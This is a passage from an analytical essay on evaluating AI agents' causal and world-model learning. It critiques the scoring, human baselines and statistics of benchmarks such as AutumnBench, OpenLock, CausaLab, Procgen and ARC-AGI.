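- **Change detection.** One rule changes while the agent is playing, and the agent has to identify the first moment that would have been impossible under the old rules.
- **Planning.** The agent has to produce a given pattern in part of the grid, without resetting.

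AutumnBench's planning task sets a new goal, and its change detection task alters a mechanism but only requires the agent to notice the change. None of the benchmark's tasks measures whether an agent can pursue a goal under an altered mechanism.

Warrier and colleagues tested five models from 2025 and later added Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026. These are the scores in percent:

| Model | Masked-frame prediction | Change detection | Planning |
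|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2 | 9.5 | 34.9 |
| o3 | 27.9 | 22.2 | 32.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 20.3 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6 | 11.6 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5 | 7.7 | 20.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2 | 19.8 | 55.8 |

Overall, the 2025 models scored between 15.7% and 27.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.9%. The human figure was 90.2%.

A player that learned nothing could do about as well as the 2025 models. Guessing among six options is right 17% of the time, and random play reaches the planning goal within 1,000 steps 40% of the time. In change detection, an answer gets full marks if it is exactly right or one step early, and nothing if it is earlier still. For a late answer, let x be the step the agent chose divided by the step when the change happened:

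$$\text{score} = \frac{1.377}{1 - x e^{-x}} - 1.178$$

An agent that picks step 40 when the change came at step 20 still scores 0.71, and no late answer scores less than about 0.2. Random play triggers the change within 1,000 steps 80% of the time. An agent that pressed buttons at random for 1,000 steps and then picked the last frame would therefore score at least about 0.16 on average.

This player would average about 24% across the three tasks, a higher average than three of the five 2025 models got. The models almost certainly took far fewer steps, so this doesn't mean they played worse than chance, but scores in this range are not good evidence of a world model.

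A low score isn't good evidence that an agent lacks a world model, either. Warrier and colleagues also tested a program that had the exact code of every world. It scored below the human figure on all three tasks, partly because it searched only ten moves ahead when planning.

### How good were the people?

The 517 participants each attempted five problems of the same type, and 20 people attempted each problem. The human figure of 90.2% is the score of an imaginary player, not the average score. Warrier and colleagues gave this player the 80th percentile of the 20 scores on each problem. On an all-or-nothing problem, the player gets full marks even if only five of the 20 people succeeded.

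If every problem were all-or-nothing and equally hard, people who each solved 36% of them would produce a composite score of 90%. The models had only one run per problem. Under the same rule, a model with a 27.5% chance of solving each problem would get a composite score of about 68% from 20 runs. Real problems differ in difficulty, which makes the effect smaller, but the gap between a typical person and a model could still be much narrower than it looks.

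Warrier and colleagues had a sensible reason for the composite, since many online participants make little effort. But they should also have reported the average and given the models the same number of attempts.

### Resets and stubborn beliefs

People also reset more often than the average model in 33 of the 43 worlds, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31. After a reset, people tended to repeat most of what they had just done. On a scale where 1 means the same actions in the same order, the similarity between their actions before and after a reset averaged 0.64, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for the models. Repeating a sequence with one change is a good way to isolate that change's effect. Warrier and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the resets caused the higher scores. An evaluator could test this by forbidding some people to reset.

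The models rarely experimented by waiting to see what happened without their input. In one world, Claude 4 Sonnet concluded that the left arrow key moved a blue cell right and the other three arrow keys moved it left. Its notes don't mention waiting. In the test recording, the cell moved while nobody pressed anything, so the agent had probably mistaken spontaneous movement for the effect of its key presses.

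On average, 69 to 83% of a world's rules came into play while a model explored, depending on the model, compared with 93% for people. Warrier and colleagues report that models often failed to revise their beliefs afterwards. A model tended to use its rules even when it recognised that the test contradicted them. The researchers concluded this from reading the models' reasoning, and they don't say how often it happened.

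Claude Opus 4.6 solved problems in two worlds where every earlier model had scored zero, but all the models still failed in twelve worlds. That score no longer shows how well the best models do. *DiG-bench* (2026) is a set of 70 text games with hidden rules and goals, 21 of them public. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games with a basic harness at maximum reasoning effort. It won all 21 with the paper's own harness, which has the model write its theory of the game as a program and checks the program against everything that has happened so far. DiG-bench doesn't include AutumnBench's change detection task, but these results suggest that late-2026 models are much better at learning hidden rules.

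### OpenLock: the same structure with different levers

Edmonds and colleagues introduced OpenLock in 2018 to test whether people and reinforcement learning agents could apply an abstract structure learned in one room to another. The room has seven levers and a locked door. In each attempt, the player moves two levers and then tries the door. Three sequences open it, and the player has 30 attempts to find them all.

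The levers follow one of two patterns. In the "common cause" pattern, one lever unlocks three others, and any of those three unlocks the door. In the "common effect" pattern, any of three levers unlocks a fourth, which unlocks the door. The remaining levers do nothing. The next room has the same pattern, but the levers have different positions, colours and labels, so repeating a memorised sequence doesn't work.

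People with earlier experience of the pattern needed 13.9 attempts on average to find all three solutions, compared with 20.7 for people without it. The reinforcement learning agents failed to transfer the pattern even after far more training.

Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Before Generalizing*, gave the task to four language models. To test transfer, they described the three solutions from an earlier room in the prompt. These are the average numbers of attempts, with the human figures from 2018:

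| Player | Without the earlier room | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 | −33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | −19% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 15.7 | 12.9 | −18% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | −11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | +11% |

Among the models, only Gemini's overall improvement was statistically significant. With experience, people found their first solution in 5.0 attempts instead of 9.0. None of the models found its first solution significantly faster, but Gemini found its second in 1.1 attempts instead of 3.3. Xiang and colleagues conclude that people apply the structure immediately, while models can use it only after solving the new room once. They call this difference qualitative.

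That conclusion goes too far. Knowing the pattern doesn't reveal each lever's role, so it helps little with the first solution. After one success, the pattern shows which lever to keep and which to vary. Gemini improved at this stage, where it needed 1.1 attempts, close to the minimum of one. It also had less room to improve on the first solution, which it found without help in 4.8 attempts, slightly fewer than experienced people needed.

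The people had also played the earlier rooms themselves, while the models had only read about one, so some of the human improvement may come from practice with the levers. The models also had text descriptions of the room. When GPT-5.2 had only images, its success rate on the common cause pattern fell from 100% to 39%, so the way the room is presented can matter as much as its structure.

### Whether to announce the change

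An evaluator can tell the agent exactly what has changed, tell it only that something has changed, or say nothing. Suppose the tank's valve now runs at half speed. An agent that is told this should open the valve for twenty seconds instead of ten. An agent that is told only that something has changed should test the parts first, and an agent that is told nothing has to notice the change itself.

Running all three versions shows where an agent fails. If it does badly even when it knows exactly what changed, it can't use the information. If it succeeds only with a full description, it has trouble working out what changed. If it succeeds with a general warning but not without one, it has trouble noticing that something changed. The evaluator should also give the warning in some rooms where nothing has changed, to catch agents that abandon correct beliefs whenever someone questions them.

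AutumnBench announces its rule change both before exploration and at the start of the test, so surprise doesn't explain the low scores on change detection. The early announcement also lets agents explore with a particular task in mind. To test whether an agent has learned a model useful for many purposes, an evaluator would reveal the task only after exploration ended.

Tests with unannounced changes come closer to ordinary use. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), language models play a grid puzzle in which hazards spread, rules may change, and the player may suddenly be somewhere else. Some agents committed to early hypotheses and failed to adjust. Others checked more often, which made them more efficient but sometimes meant they finished fewer puzzles.

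The harness can detect changes for the agent. Schema predicts the result of each action and cancels the rest of the plan at the first wrong prediction. When Zeng and colleagues removed this check, Claude Opus 4.8's score on ten difficult games fell from 72.9% to 52.4%. In one game, the agent continued for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction, still assuming it could reuse a refuelling station. Evaluators testing whether the model itself detects changes should therefore turn such checks off.

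### Transfer or fast relearning?

An agent that does well an hour after the change may have transferred what it knew or just learned the new system quickly. To distinguish between these, the evaluator needs a control, such as a fresh copy of the agent that starts in the changed environment. Suppose the experienced agent succeeds 60% of the time on its first attempt, the fresh copy succeeds 10% of the time, and both reach 90% by their tenth attempt. Earlier learning gave the experienced agent a large advantage at first, but an evaluator who compared only the tenth attempts would miss it.

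Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses a similar comparison to measure learning. An agent plays an obscure board game ten times, taking notes, and only the last two games count. In the control runs, it plays only two games, and both count. The difference in scores measures how much the eight practice games helped. In July 2026, the difference was negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, practice helped Claude Opus 5.5 complete five more of the game's 21 objectives in one setting, and other leading models two or three more. The game stays the same, so this measures learning rather than transfer. An evaluator could test transfer by changing the rules just before the scored games and making the same comparison.

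First attempts provide little data. An evaluator needs about 40 runs of each kind to distinguish a success rate of 80% from one of 50%, and each run needs a fresh copy of the agent. A long first attempt also gives the agent time to relearn, so the evaluator should score only choices made before any feedback, such as the number of seconds in the tank room.

The first attempt also doesn't test what an agent knows if that knowledge can't help it yet, as in OpenLock. There, the evaluator should compare the agents at the first choice where knowing the structure would make a difference, which usually comes after an agent has found one solution.

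A fresh copy also lacks practice with the controls, so the experienced agent may do better for reasons unrelated to what it learned about causes. *Theory-based Causal Transfer* (2019) addresses this by moving the agent, after it has learned one OpenLock pattern, to a room that has an extra lever and follows either the same pattern or the other one. Practice with levers and doors should help equally in either case. If the agent has carried over the pattern itself, it should do better when the new room follows the same pattern, and it may do worse than a beginner when the room follows the other one.

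## Scoring predictions and recovered mechanisms separately

An agent can predict a system's behaviour correctly with a wrong or incomplete idea of its causes, or know the causes and still predict the wrong values. AutumnBench scores only behaviour, and ARC-AGI-3 measures how few actions the agent needs. An evaluator who wants to know whether the agent found the mechanism needs a separate score for that.

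### Comparing two graphs

Suppose the true causal graph of a crystal has six arrows, and an agent names five after experimenting:

| Arrow | In the true graph? | Did the agent name it? |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation → temperature | Yes | Yes |
| Temperature → frequency | Yes | Yes |
| Conductivity → frequency | Yes | Yes |
| Radiation → conductivity | Yes | No |
| Temperature → conductivity | Yes | No |
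| Density → frequency | Yes | No |
| Radiation → density | No | Yes |
| Temperature → density | No | Yes |

Edge precision is the share of the agent's arrows that are right, which is 3 out of 5, or 0.6. Edge recall is the share of the true arrows that the agent named, which is 3 out of 6, or 0.5. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 + 0.5} \approx 0.55$$

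F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. An agent that named only one arrow, and got it right, would have a precision of 1 but an F1 of 0.29.

Structural Hamming distance is the number of arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to turn the agent's graph into the true one. Here one would remove two and add three, so the distance is 5. If the agent had written "conductivity → temperature" instead of "temperature → density", reversing that arrow would correct two errors at once, so the distance would be 4, but precision, recall and F1 would stay the same.

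*The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) warns that when the true graph has few arrows, an empty graph can have a lower distance than one that contains many of the right arrows. If the true graph has three arrows, an agent that finds all three but adds four false ones is at distance 4, while an agent that proposes no arrows is at distance 3.

### Errors that matter and errors that don't

These scores count every arrow equally, although a mistaken arrow can make many predictions wrong or none at all. *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2013) gives an example with five variables. In the true graph, X1 affects X2, and both affect Y1, Y2 and Y3. One wrong graph adds an arrow from Y1 to Y2, and another reverses the arrow between X1 and X2. Both are at Hamming distance 1 from the true graph.

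The extra arrow does no harm if there is plenty of data, because anyone who fits the equations will find that Y1 has no effect on Y2. The reversed arrow makes X1, a confounder, look like an effect of X2, so estimates of X2's effect on the three Ys include some of X1's influence. Structural intervention distance counts the pairs of variables for which the graph gives the wrong effect of one on the other. It is 0 for the extra arrow and 8 out of 20 for the reversed one.

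This measure has the opposite weakness to Hamming distance. Any graph that contains all the true arrows scores a perfect 0, however many false ones it adds. The measure also assumes that someone will estimate the size of each effect from unlimited data, but an agent usually states the sizes itself and may get them wrong.

Coefficient accuracy measures whether the coefficients in the agent's equation are correct. Suppose a crystal's frequency is really 20 + 2 × temperature + conductivity + 3 × density, and the agent writes 20 + 2 × temperature + 4 × conductivity. Leaving out the constant, one of the agent's two coefficients is right and the true equation has three, which gives a coefficient F1 of 0.4. But the agent still predicts the frequency perfectly for a crystal with temperature 10, conductivity 5 and density 5, because both equations give 60.

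The mistake shows up when somebody intervenes. Raising the density by 2 raises the frequency by 6, but the agent expects no change. Interventional prediction error is the average size of such misses over a set of interventions, preferably ones the agent hasn't tried. When outcomes are random, one can compare probabilities instead. Gentzel, Garant and Jensen (2019), in *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data*, use total variation distance:

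$$TV = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{o} \left| P(o \mid do(t)) - \hat{P}(o \mid do(t)) \right|$$

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o of an intervention t. P is the true probability of each outcome, and P̂ is the probability the agent predicts. If switching on lamp X lights lamp Y 90% of the time and the agent predicts 50%, the probabilities differ by 0.4 for each of the two outcomes (Y lit and Y unlit), so the distance is half of 0.4 + 0.4, or 0.4.

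Gentzel and colleagues found 91 recent computer science papers that evaluated a causal method. Fifty scored the graph, and only 13 scored predictions about interventions. In synthetic tests of a standard graph-learning algorithm, Hamming distance, which scores the graph, was only very weakly correlated with total variation distance, which scores the predictions. Many models did well on one and badly on the other. Gentzel and colleagues want evaluators to keep the structural measures and add interventional ones. This seems right, since a graph score is better at showing where a model went wrong.

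### The crystal laboratory

CausaLab, which uses simulated crystals, scores an agent's prediction, graph and coefficients in the same run. The main experiments use 50 randomly generated graphs at each size from three to seven variables, including the resonance frequency.

The agent starts with two old measurement records. It can then adjust one property at a time on a test crystal, up to 12 times with four variables and 24 times with seven. Each adjustment is a shift intervention. When the agent is ready to predict the second crystal's frequency, it moves to the reactor holding that crystal and can no longer use the test crystal. The reactor shows all of the second crystal's properties except its frequency.

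At every step, the agent also fills in a form with its notes, its data, its next experiment and its current hypothesis. The hypothesis consists of a list of arrows, an equation for the frequency and its coefficients. Software turns the hypothesis into a graph and compares it with the true graph, so the evaluator can follow the agent's theory as it develops. If an entry doesn't fit the format, the software prompts the agent again, up to twice.

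These are GPT-5.2's results in the main experiments:

| Variables | Correct predictions | Precision | Recall | F1 | Hamming distance | Arrows in the true graph (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.3 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 80% | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 2.7 | 8.8 |
| 7 | 64% | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 4.8 | 10.3 |

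Prediction scores and graph scores can rank models differently. With seven variables, Qwen3.5 in its thinking mode predicted 36% of frequencies correctly and GPT-5-mini 16%, but GPT-5-mini's graphs had the higher F1, 0.52 compared with 0.39. Without thinking, Qwen3.5's graphs had an average Hamming distance of 10.8, slightly worse than the 10.3 that empty graphs would have scored. Yet 48% of the arrows it named were right, compared with about a quarter if it had picked them at random, so it had learned something about the crystals that the Hamming distance doesn't show.

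The gap between the scores widened when Yang and colleagues added squared terms to the equations for the same 50 four-variable graphs. GPT-5-mini's correct predictions fell from 48% to 24% and its coefficient F1 from 0.59 to 0.25, while its graph F1 fell only from 0.79 to 0.74. The model still found most of the causes but was much worse at working out how strong they were.

### Right answers with most of the graph missing

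On six-variable crystals, GPT-5.2 had a 92% success rate after studying 20 records, but its graph F1 was only 0.47. The project's website, *Can an LLM agent discover a causal law*, describes this observation-only result as the right number and the wrong graph. With 5 records and up to 20 experiments, GPT-5.2's success rate was 80% and its graph F1 was 0.80.

"Wrong" is misleading here, because when GPT-5.2 could only observe, every arrow it named was correct (precision 1.00), though it left out about two thirds of the true arrows (recall 0.32). Its coefficient F1 for the frequency equation was also 1.00. It had therefore found the mechanism that the task required and written down almost nothing about the rest of the crystal, which it didn't need because the reactor shows all the other properties.

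Leaving those arrows out may have been right, since their direction often can't be determined from observation alone. An agent that can't experiment is instructed to be explicit about what remains ambiguous, but it can't mark an arrow as undecided in the scored form. A fairer score would give the agent credit for saying that an arrow could point either way. *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (2026) does something similar for graph-learning algorithms by measuring the distance between classes of graphs that can't be distinguished with the available data, instead of between single graphs.

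The missing arrows would still matter for other purposes. Someone who wants to raise the frequency by adjusting the radiation has to know that radiation works through temperature, and the graphs GPT-5.2 drew from observation alone would often not have helped. With experiments, GPT-5.2 found many of the missing arrows. Recall rose to 0.78, though precision fell to 0.89.

Surprisingly, predictions got worse when the agent could experiment. The gap between 92% and 80% could by itself be due to chance, assuming 50 runs each, but the drop is probably real because GPT-5.2 scored 86 to 92% with each of three observation-only budgets and 72 to 80% with each of three mixed ones. Yang and colleagues don't explain it. Perhaps an agent that tries to map the whole crystal attends less to the one equation the prediction depends on.

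### Someone else's ideal experiments

Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini the results of well-chosen experiments instead of letting it run its own:

| | Correct predictions | Graph F1 | Coefficient F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four variables, own experiments | 48% | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Four variables, ideal experiments | 90% | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Six variables, own experiments | 24% | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Six variables, ideal experiments | 44% | 0.57 | 0.50 |

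They conclude that ideal results help an agent fit the frequency equation but can't replace the structural information it gets from choosing experiments itself. This is hard to accept as stated, since the results contain the same information whether or not the agent chose the experiments.

The coefficient scores suggest another explanation for the lower graph scores, which may reflect poorer record-keeping. With four variables, the agent predicted 90% of frequencies correctly, but the equations it wrote down scored only 0.64, so it evidently knew more than it wrote. An agent that runs its own experiments revises its written hypothesis after each result, while one that receives all the results at once has fewer occasions to do so. To check this explanation, an evaluator could reveal the ideal results one at a time and ask for a full hypothesis after each.

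### Early stopping, and how many runs an evaluator needs

Agents in CausaLab rarely failed for lack of experiments. In the four- and five-variable tests, both successful and failed agents left about half of their experiment budget unused. Successful agents' final hypotheses matched 90.8% of the data they had collected, while failed agents' final hypotheses matched 45.6%. This gap is expected, because a wrong equation usually fits badly. It also means that the failed agents already had evidence against their hypotheses, and experiments left to run, when they committed to an answer.

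Allowing more experiments didn't help much. Starting from three records on four-variable crystals, GPT-5-mini predicted 62% correctly with a limit of 3 experiments, 64% with 6, 66% with 12 and 58% with 24. Yang and colleagues then required the agent to check its hypothesis against its data before answering. Correct predictions rose from 48% to 60%, and they present the check as a simple fix for early stopping.

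The baseline of 48% comes from 50 runs, which means 24 successes. Yang and colleagues don't state the number of runs with the checking step. If it was also 50, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.52}{50} + \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{50}} \approx 0.099$$

or about 10 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 31. More runs with the checking step wouldn't be enough to settle it. Even with infinitely many, the uncertainty in the baseline alone would leave a standard error of 7 points, and the interval would still include zero.

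Chance can shift success rates in the same experiments by several percentage points. GPT-5-mini's success rate rose from 48% to 54% in one setting with an added hidden disturbance, which should have made the task harder.

The checking step may still help. If we start with no opinion about either success rate and assume 50 runs of each kind, the probability that it helps is about 88%. That is enough to justify testing it again, but not to report a 12-point improvement. An evaluator would need about 270 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of that size. Ideal experiments raised the rate from 48% to 90%, a difference of about five standard errors, so 50 runs of each kind were plenty to detect their effect.

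A paired comparison can give more information from the same runs. If both versions of the agent faced the same 50 crystals, the evaluator can look at the crystals where only one version succeeded. Suppose the checking step turned six failures into successes and no successes into failures. If the step had no effect, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only 3% of the time. If the step instead turned ten failures into successes and four successes into failures, the net gain would be the same, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 18% of the time. Evaluators should therefore publish the result for each crystal as well as the totals.

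The standard formula also understates uncertainty in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The formula fails when an agent gets everything right. GPT-5.2 solved all 50 three-variable crystals, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 93% to 100%.

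They also warn against treating related questions as independent. Fifty six-variable crystals contain about 440 true arrows, but the sample size is still 50, because an agent that misunderstands a crystal will get several of its arrows wrong together.

### Planets without gravity

Graph scores require an agent that can state a graph. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) devised a test for a mechanism in a model that can only predict. They give the model a few examples of a new task that is easy for anyone who knows the mechanism, and look at how it fills in the rest.

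Their main model was a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, with 109 million parameters. It learned to predict the positions of planets from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them, before Isaac Newton explained them by a force proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The researchers wanted to know whether the model had learned Newton's force law.

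They trained it further to output the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They then trained it on the size of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems, tested it on others, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its answers followed. On five samples of test points, the program found five different laws, all nonsensical. One was

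$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$$

which doesn't involve distance at all. A simple method that had direct access to the true masses, positions and velocities produced answers from which the program recovered Newton's law all five times, so the procedure can find the law when it is there.

A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so a model can't work out the full force from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two force readings from each test system in the training data. After that, only the distance varies within a system. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the recovered law was still wrong.

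Vafa and colleagues also tested models trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The models almost always predicted a legal next move, but when trained on new tasks, they tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Like GPT-5.2 with its crystals, they had learned the part of the system that their task rewarded. That part was still useful, since after a little more training the transformer could tell which player had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that hadn't seen the game before.

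The researchers also gave o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro the orbits from five solar systems, with ten force values for each, without saying what the values represented. Most of the models' predictions were poor too. This was a small test of models that are now far behind the best, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

### Ellipses or forces?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the planet model failed because of how Vafa and colleagues had encoded position. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the model started training with no information about which bins were close together. It never fully learned this. The best linear estimate of position from its symbols had an R² of about 0.86, and without an accurate representation of position, a model can't calculate the distances on which gravity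 depends.

Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on ordinary coordinates, adding noise so that small errors wouldn't snowball. They varied how many past positions the model could see and measured how accurately they could read various quantities from its internal states:

| Past positions the model could see | Gravitational force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
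| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model fitted an ellipse and extended it when it had a long history of positions. With only two positions, it could not fit an ellipse well and represented the force instead. The ellipse-fitting version made better long-range predictions because noise affected it less.

This reply weakens any claim that training on prediction can't produce a force law, but it strengthens Vafa and colleagues' main point that accurate prediction doesn't show that a model has one. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, selecting the model that predicted best would have meant choosing the one with the less precise representation of force.

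Whether the ellipse model is a failure depends on what will change. It predicts the paths of undisturbed planets as well as a model of forces does. If a passing object knocked a planet onto a new path, a model that used the last two positions could follow it almost at once, but one that fitted a curve to the last hundred would make errors for some time, because some of those positions would come from the old orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that only models of forces will cope with radically new situations. Knocking a simulated planet off course would test this directly.

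### Stated and enacted models

An agent's stated hypothesis is what it writes, and its enacted model is the one that fits its choices and predictions. Either can be more accurate than the other. In one CausaLab test, GPT-5.2 had no old records and could run only three experiments on each four-variable crystal. It predicted every frequency correctly, but the coefficients it stated scored 0.34. The frequency scale runs from 0 to 10,000 hertz, so it can hardly have guessed them all and must have calculated them in some way that its written hypotheses didn't record.

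Agents can also state the right answer and then fail to act on it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), language models repeatedly chose between options with unknown rewards, using a formula that favours options they have seldom tried. Their written reasoning correctly identified the option the formula recommended in 89% of cases, but they often chose a different one. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that agents in simple grid worlds often reflected information about the task more reliably in their reports and internal states than in their behaviour.

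Such results are the main argument for scoring only behaviour. If an agent's statements don't match its actions, and the agent will be used to act, the score should depend on its actions.

Equivalent models can also have different causal graphs. Suppose temperature is always 1 + 2 × radiation, and frequency is 20 + 2 × temperature. An agent that writes frequency as 22 + 4 × radiation will always predict it correctly unless somebody changes the temperature directly. If the laboratory has no control for that, no experiment can distinguish the two versions. But the agent still loses marks because it has drawn an arrow from radiation to frequency that isn't in the true graph.

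Behaviour tests only the parts of an agent's causal model that the task uses. A 92% success rate couldn't show that GPT-5.2 had left most of the crystal's graph blank. There is also good evidence that written reasoning can steer an agent, though not that the reasoning is complete. When Okcu and colleagues inserted the beginning of the reasoning from a different decision and made the agent act immediately, its action followed the inserted reasoning.

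The right measure depends on who will use the mechanism. If people will use it, as when an agent does scientific research for them, they need a correct statement of it. The evaluator should then score graphs and coefficients, without penalizing differences that the permitted experiments couldn't detect. If the agent will act alone, its regret after a change matters more. Scoring predictions about untried interventions is a good compromise. It doesn't require a graph, gives equivalent models equal marks, and lets the evaluator test parts of the system that the main task doesn't involve.

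When behaviour is poor, the evaluator also needs to know whether the agent misread the situation or failed to act on a correct reading. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) separates these by comparing each agent with a program that reasons ideally from the same limited information. An agent scores 0 if it does no better than a rule that ignores the warning signs, and 1 if it matches the program. If the program could see the hidden state, the agent would lose points for not knowing things it had no way to find out. A separate measure tracks how often an agent acts on a correct diagnosis.

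An evaluator can also test whether an agent uses the causal model it states, by asking about a case where the stated model and the true one give different answers. If the agent has written that frequency is 20 + 3 × temperature, and the true coefficient is 2, the evaluator can ask for the frequency at a temperature of 10. An answer of 50 fits the statement, while 40 suggests that the agent is relying on something more accurate than what it wrote. One answer could be a slip, so the evaluator should ask many questions in different forms. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar standard to a language model that must act without knowing which of two states the world is in. If the language model acts on a belief, a single number for the strength of that belief should be enough to predict its answers to all the questions reasonably well.

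## When the agent was trained on the same family of environments

An agent that has practised on thousands of similar crystals already knows the controls, the usual form of the equations and an order of experiments that works, even when the crystal is freshly generated. Such an agent may pass every test described so far and still be unable to learn any other kind of system. An evaluator therefore needs to know how similar the test environments are to the ones the agent trained on.

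### Four degrees of closeness

| Relation to training | Example | The most that a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Same instance | A crystal from the training set | The agent can reproduce an answer |
| New sample from the same generator | A crystal with newly drawn equations | The agent has a method that works for this generator |
| Same format, new mechanisms | The same laboratory, but some properties now respond after a delay | The agent can learn a kind of mechanism it hasn't practised on, if it knows the controls |
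| Different format | An electrical circuit that the agent rewires by typing commands | The agent's way of learning isn't tied to one set of controls and displays |

The table may underrate an agent. An agent that meets a crystal it saw in training might work everything out from scratch, but it would get the same score as if it had remembered the answer.

A new format can also hide old mechanisms. If the circuit obeys the same equations as the crystals, an agent that recognizes this can use its usual method. To test whether an agent can learn something unfamiliar, the evaluator has to change both the format and the mechanisms. But a failure is then harder to interpret because the agent may have misread the display or mistyped the commands.

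Testing an agent on new samples from a familiar generator is reasonable if the agent will only ever work on such samples. For example, it makes sense to test an agent on crystals if it will run the crystal laboratory. But the result doesn't show that the agent can learn unfamiliar systems.

### A generator with 220 combinations

Suppose a generator builds each game from 3 of 12 mechanisms, such as keys that open doors, slippery ice, and switches that reverse gravity. The number of possible combinations is

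$$\binom{12}{3} = 220$$

A developer trains an agent on 5,000 random games. Each combination comes up about 23 times on average, and the chance of missing even one is about 1 in 35 million. Even 500 games would cover about 90% of the combinations.

The evaluator then generates games with new layouts and colours, but the agent has already practised on every combination of mechanisms. The test therefore mostly measures recall, because the agent only needs to recognise which of the 220 combinations it is facing, and eight well-chosen yes-or-no observations could be enough for that.

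Now suppose the developer leaves two mechanisms out of training, say the ice and the gravity switches. The other ten allow 120 combinations, so the agent has never seen 100 of the 220. Of these 100, 90 contain one new mechanism and two familiar ones, and 10 contain both new mechanisms.

The evaluator should report results for these groups separately. An agent that wins 95% of games with familiar combinations and 30% of the others would win about 65% of games drawn at random from all 220. That figure would make it look like a moderately good learner, even though it learns new games poorly and only plays familiar ones very well.

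A milder version keeps every mechanism in training but never puts ice and gravity switches in the same game. The 10 combinations that contain both then test whether the agent can combine two mechanisms it learned separately.

### How many levels it takes to master a game

Most real generators have too many possible outputs for training to cover. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, a benchmark of 16 simple video games with generated levels. They measured how many levels an agent must train on before new levels are no harder for it than old ones. For each game, they trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, always for 200 million time steps, and then tested them on the full range of levels.

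With small training sets, agents in almost every game did much better on the levels they had practised than on new ones. The gap narrowed as the number of training levels grew, but closing it took as many as 10,000. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also improved the agents' scores on the training levels, even though they had more to remember. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that agents were by then applying what they had learned on some levels to others.

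In another experiment, the levels always came in the same order. An agent moved to the next level when it won and went back to the start when it lost. Most agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers randomized the order, the agents' scores showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

Closing the gap between training and test levels shows that an agent has mastered one game's level generator, but not that it could learn a different game. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 Procgen competition whose organisers created four extra games and held them back for the evaluation. Holding games back also guards against entrants tuning their methods to the 16 public games.

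### What may have happened to ARC-AGI-1 and 2

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input. People wrote every puzzle, and each has its own logic. The ARC Prize Foundation bases its official scores on puzzles it hasn't published, so memorising the public answers doesn't raise a model's score.

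According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a developer can get around this protection by having a model invent and solve more puzzles of the same kind. A program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. The improved model then repeats the process, which can produce millions of puzzles. If the private puzzles resemble the public ones, many of them will also closely resemble the generated puzzles, and the model will have little left to work out during the test.

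The foundation believes that frontier models have had this kind of dense practice. When it first made the claim, it added that this may have happened "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell" (ARC Prize, 2025). Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) also say in *ARC Prize 2025*, their technical report on the 2025 contest, that they can't measure how much the practice helps.

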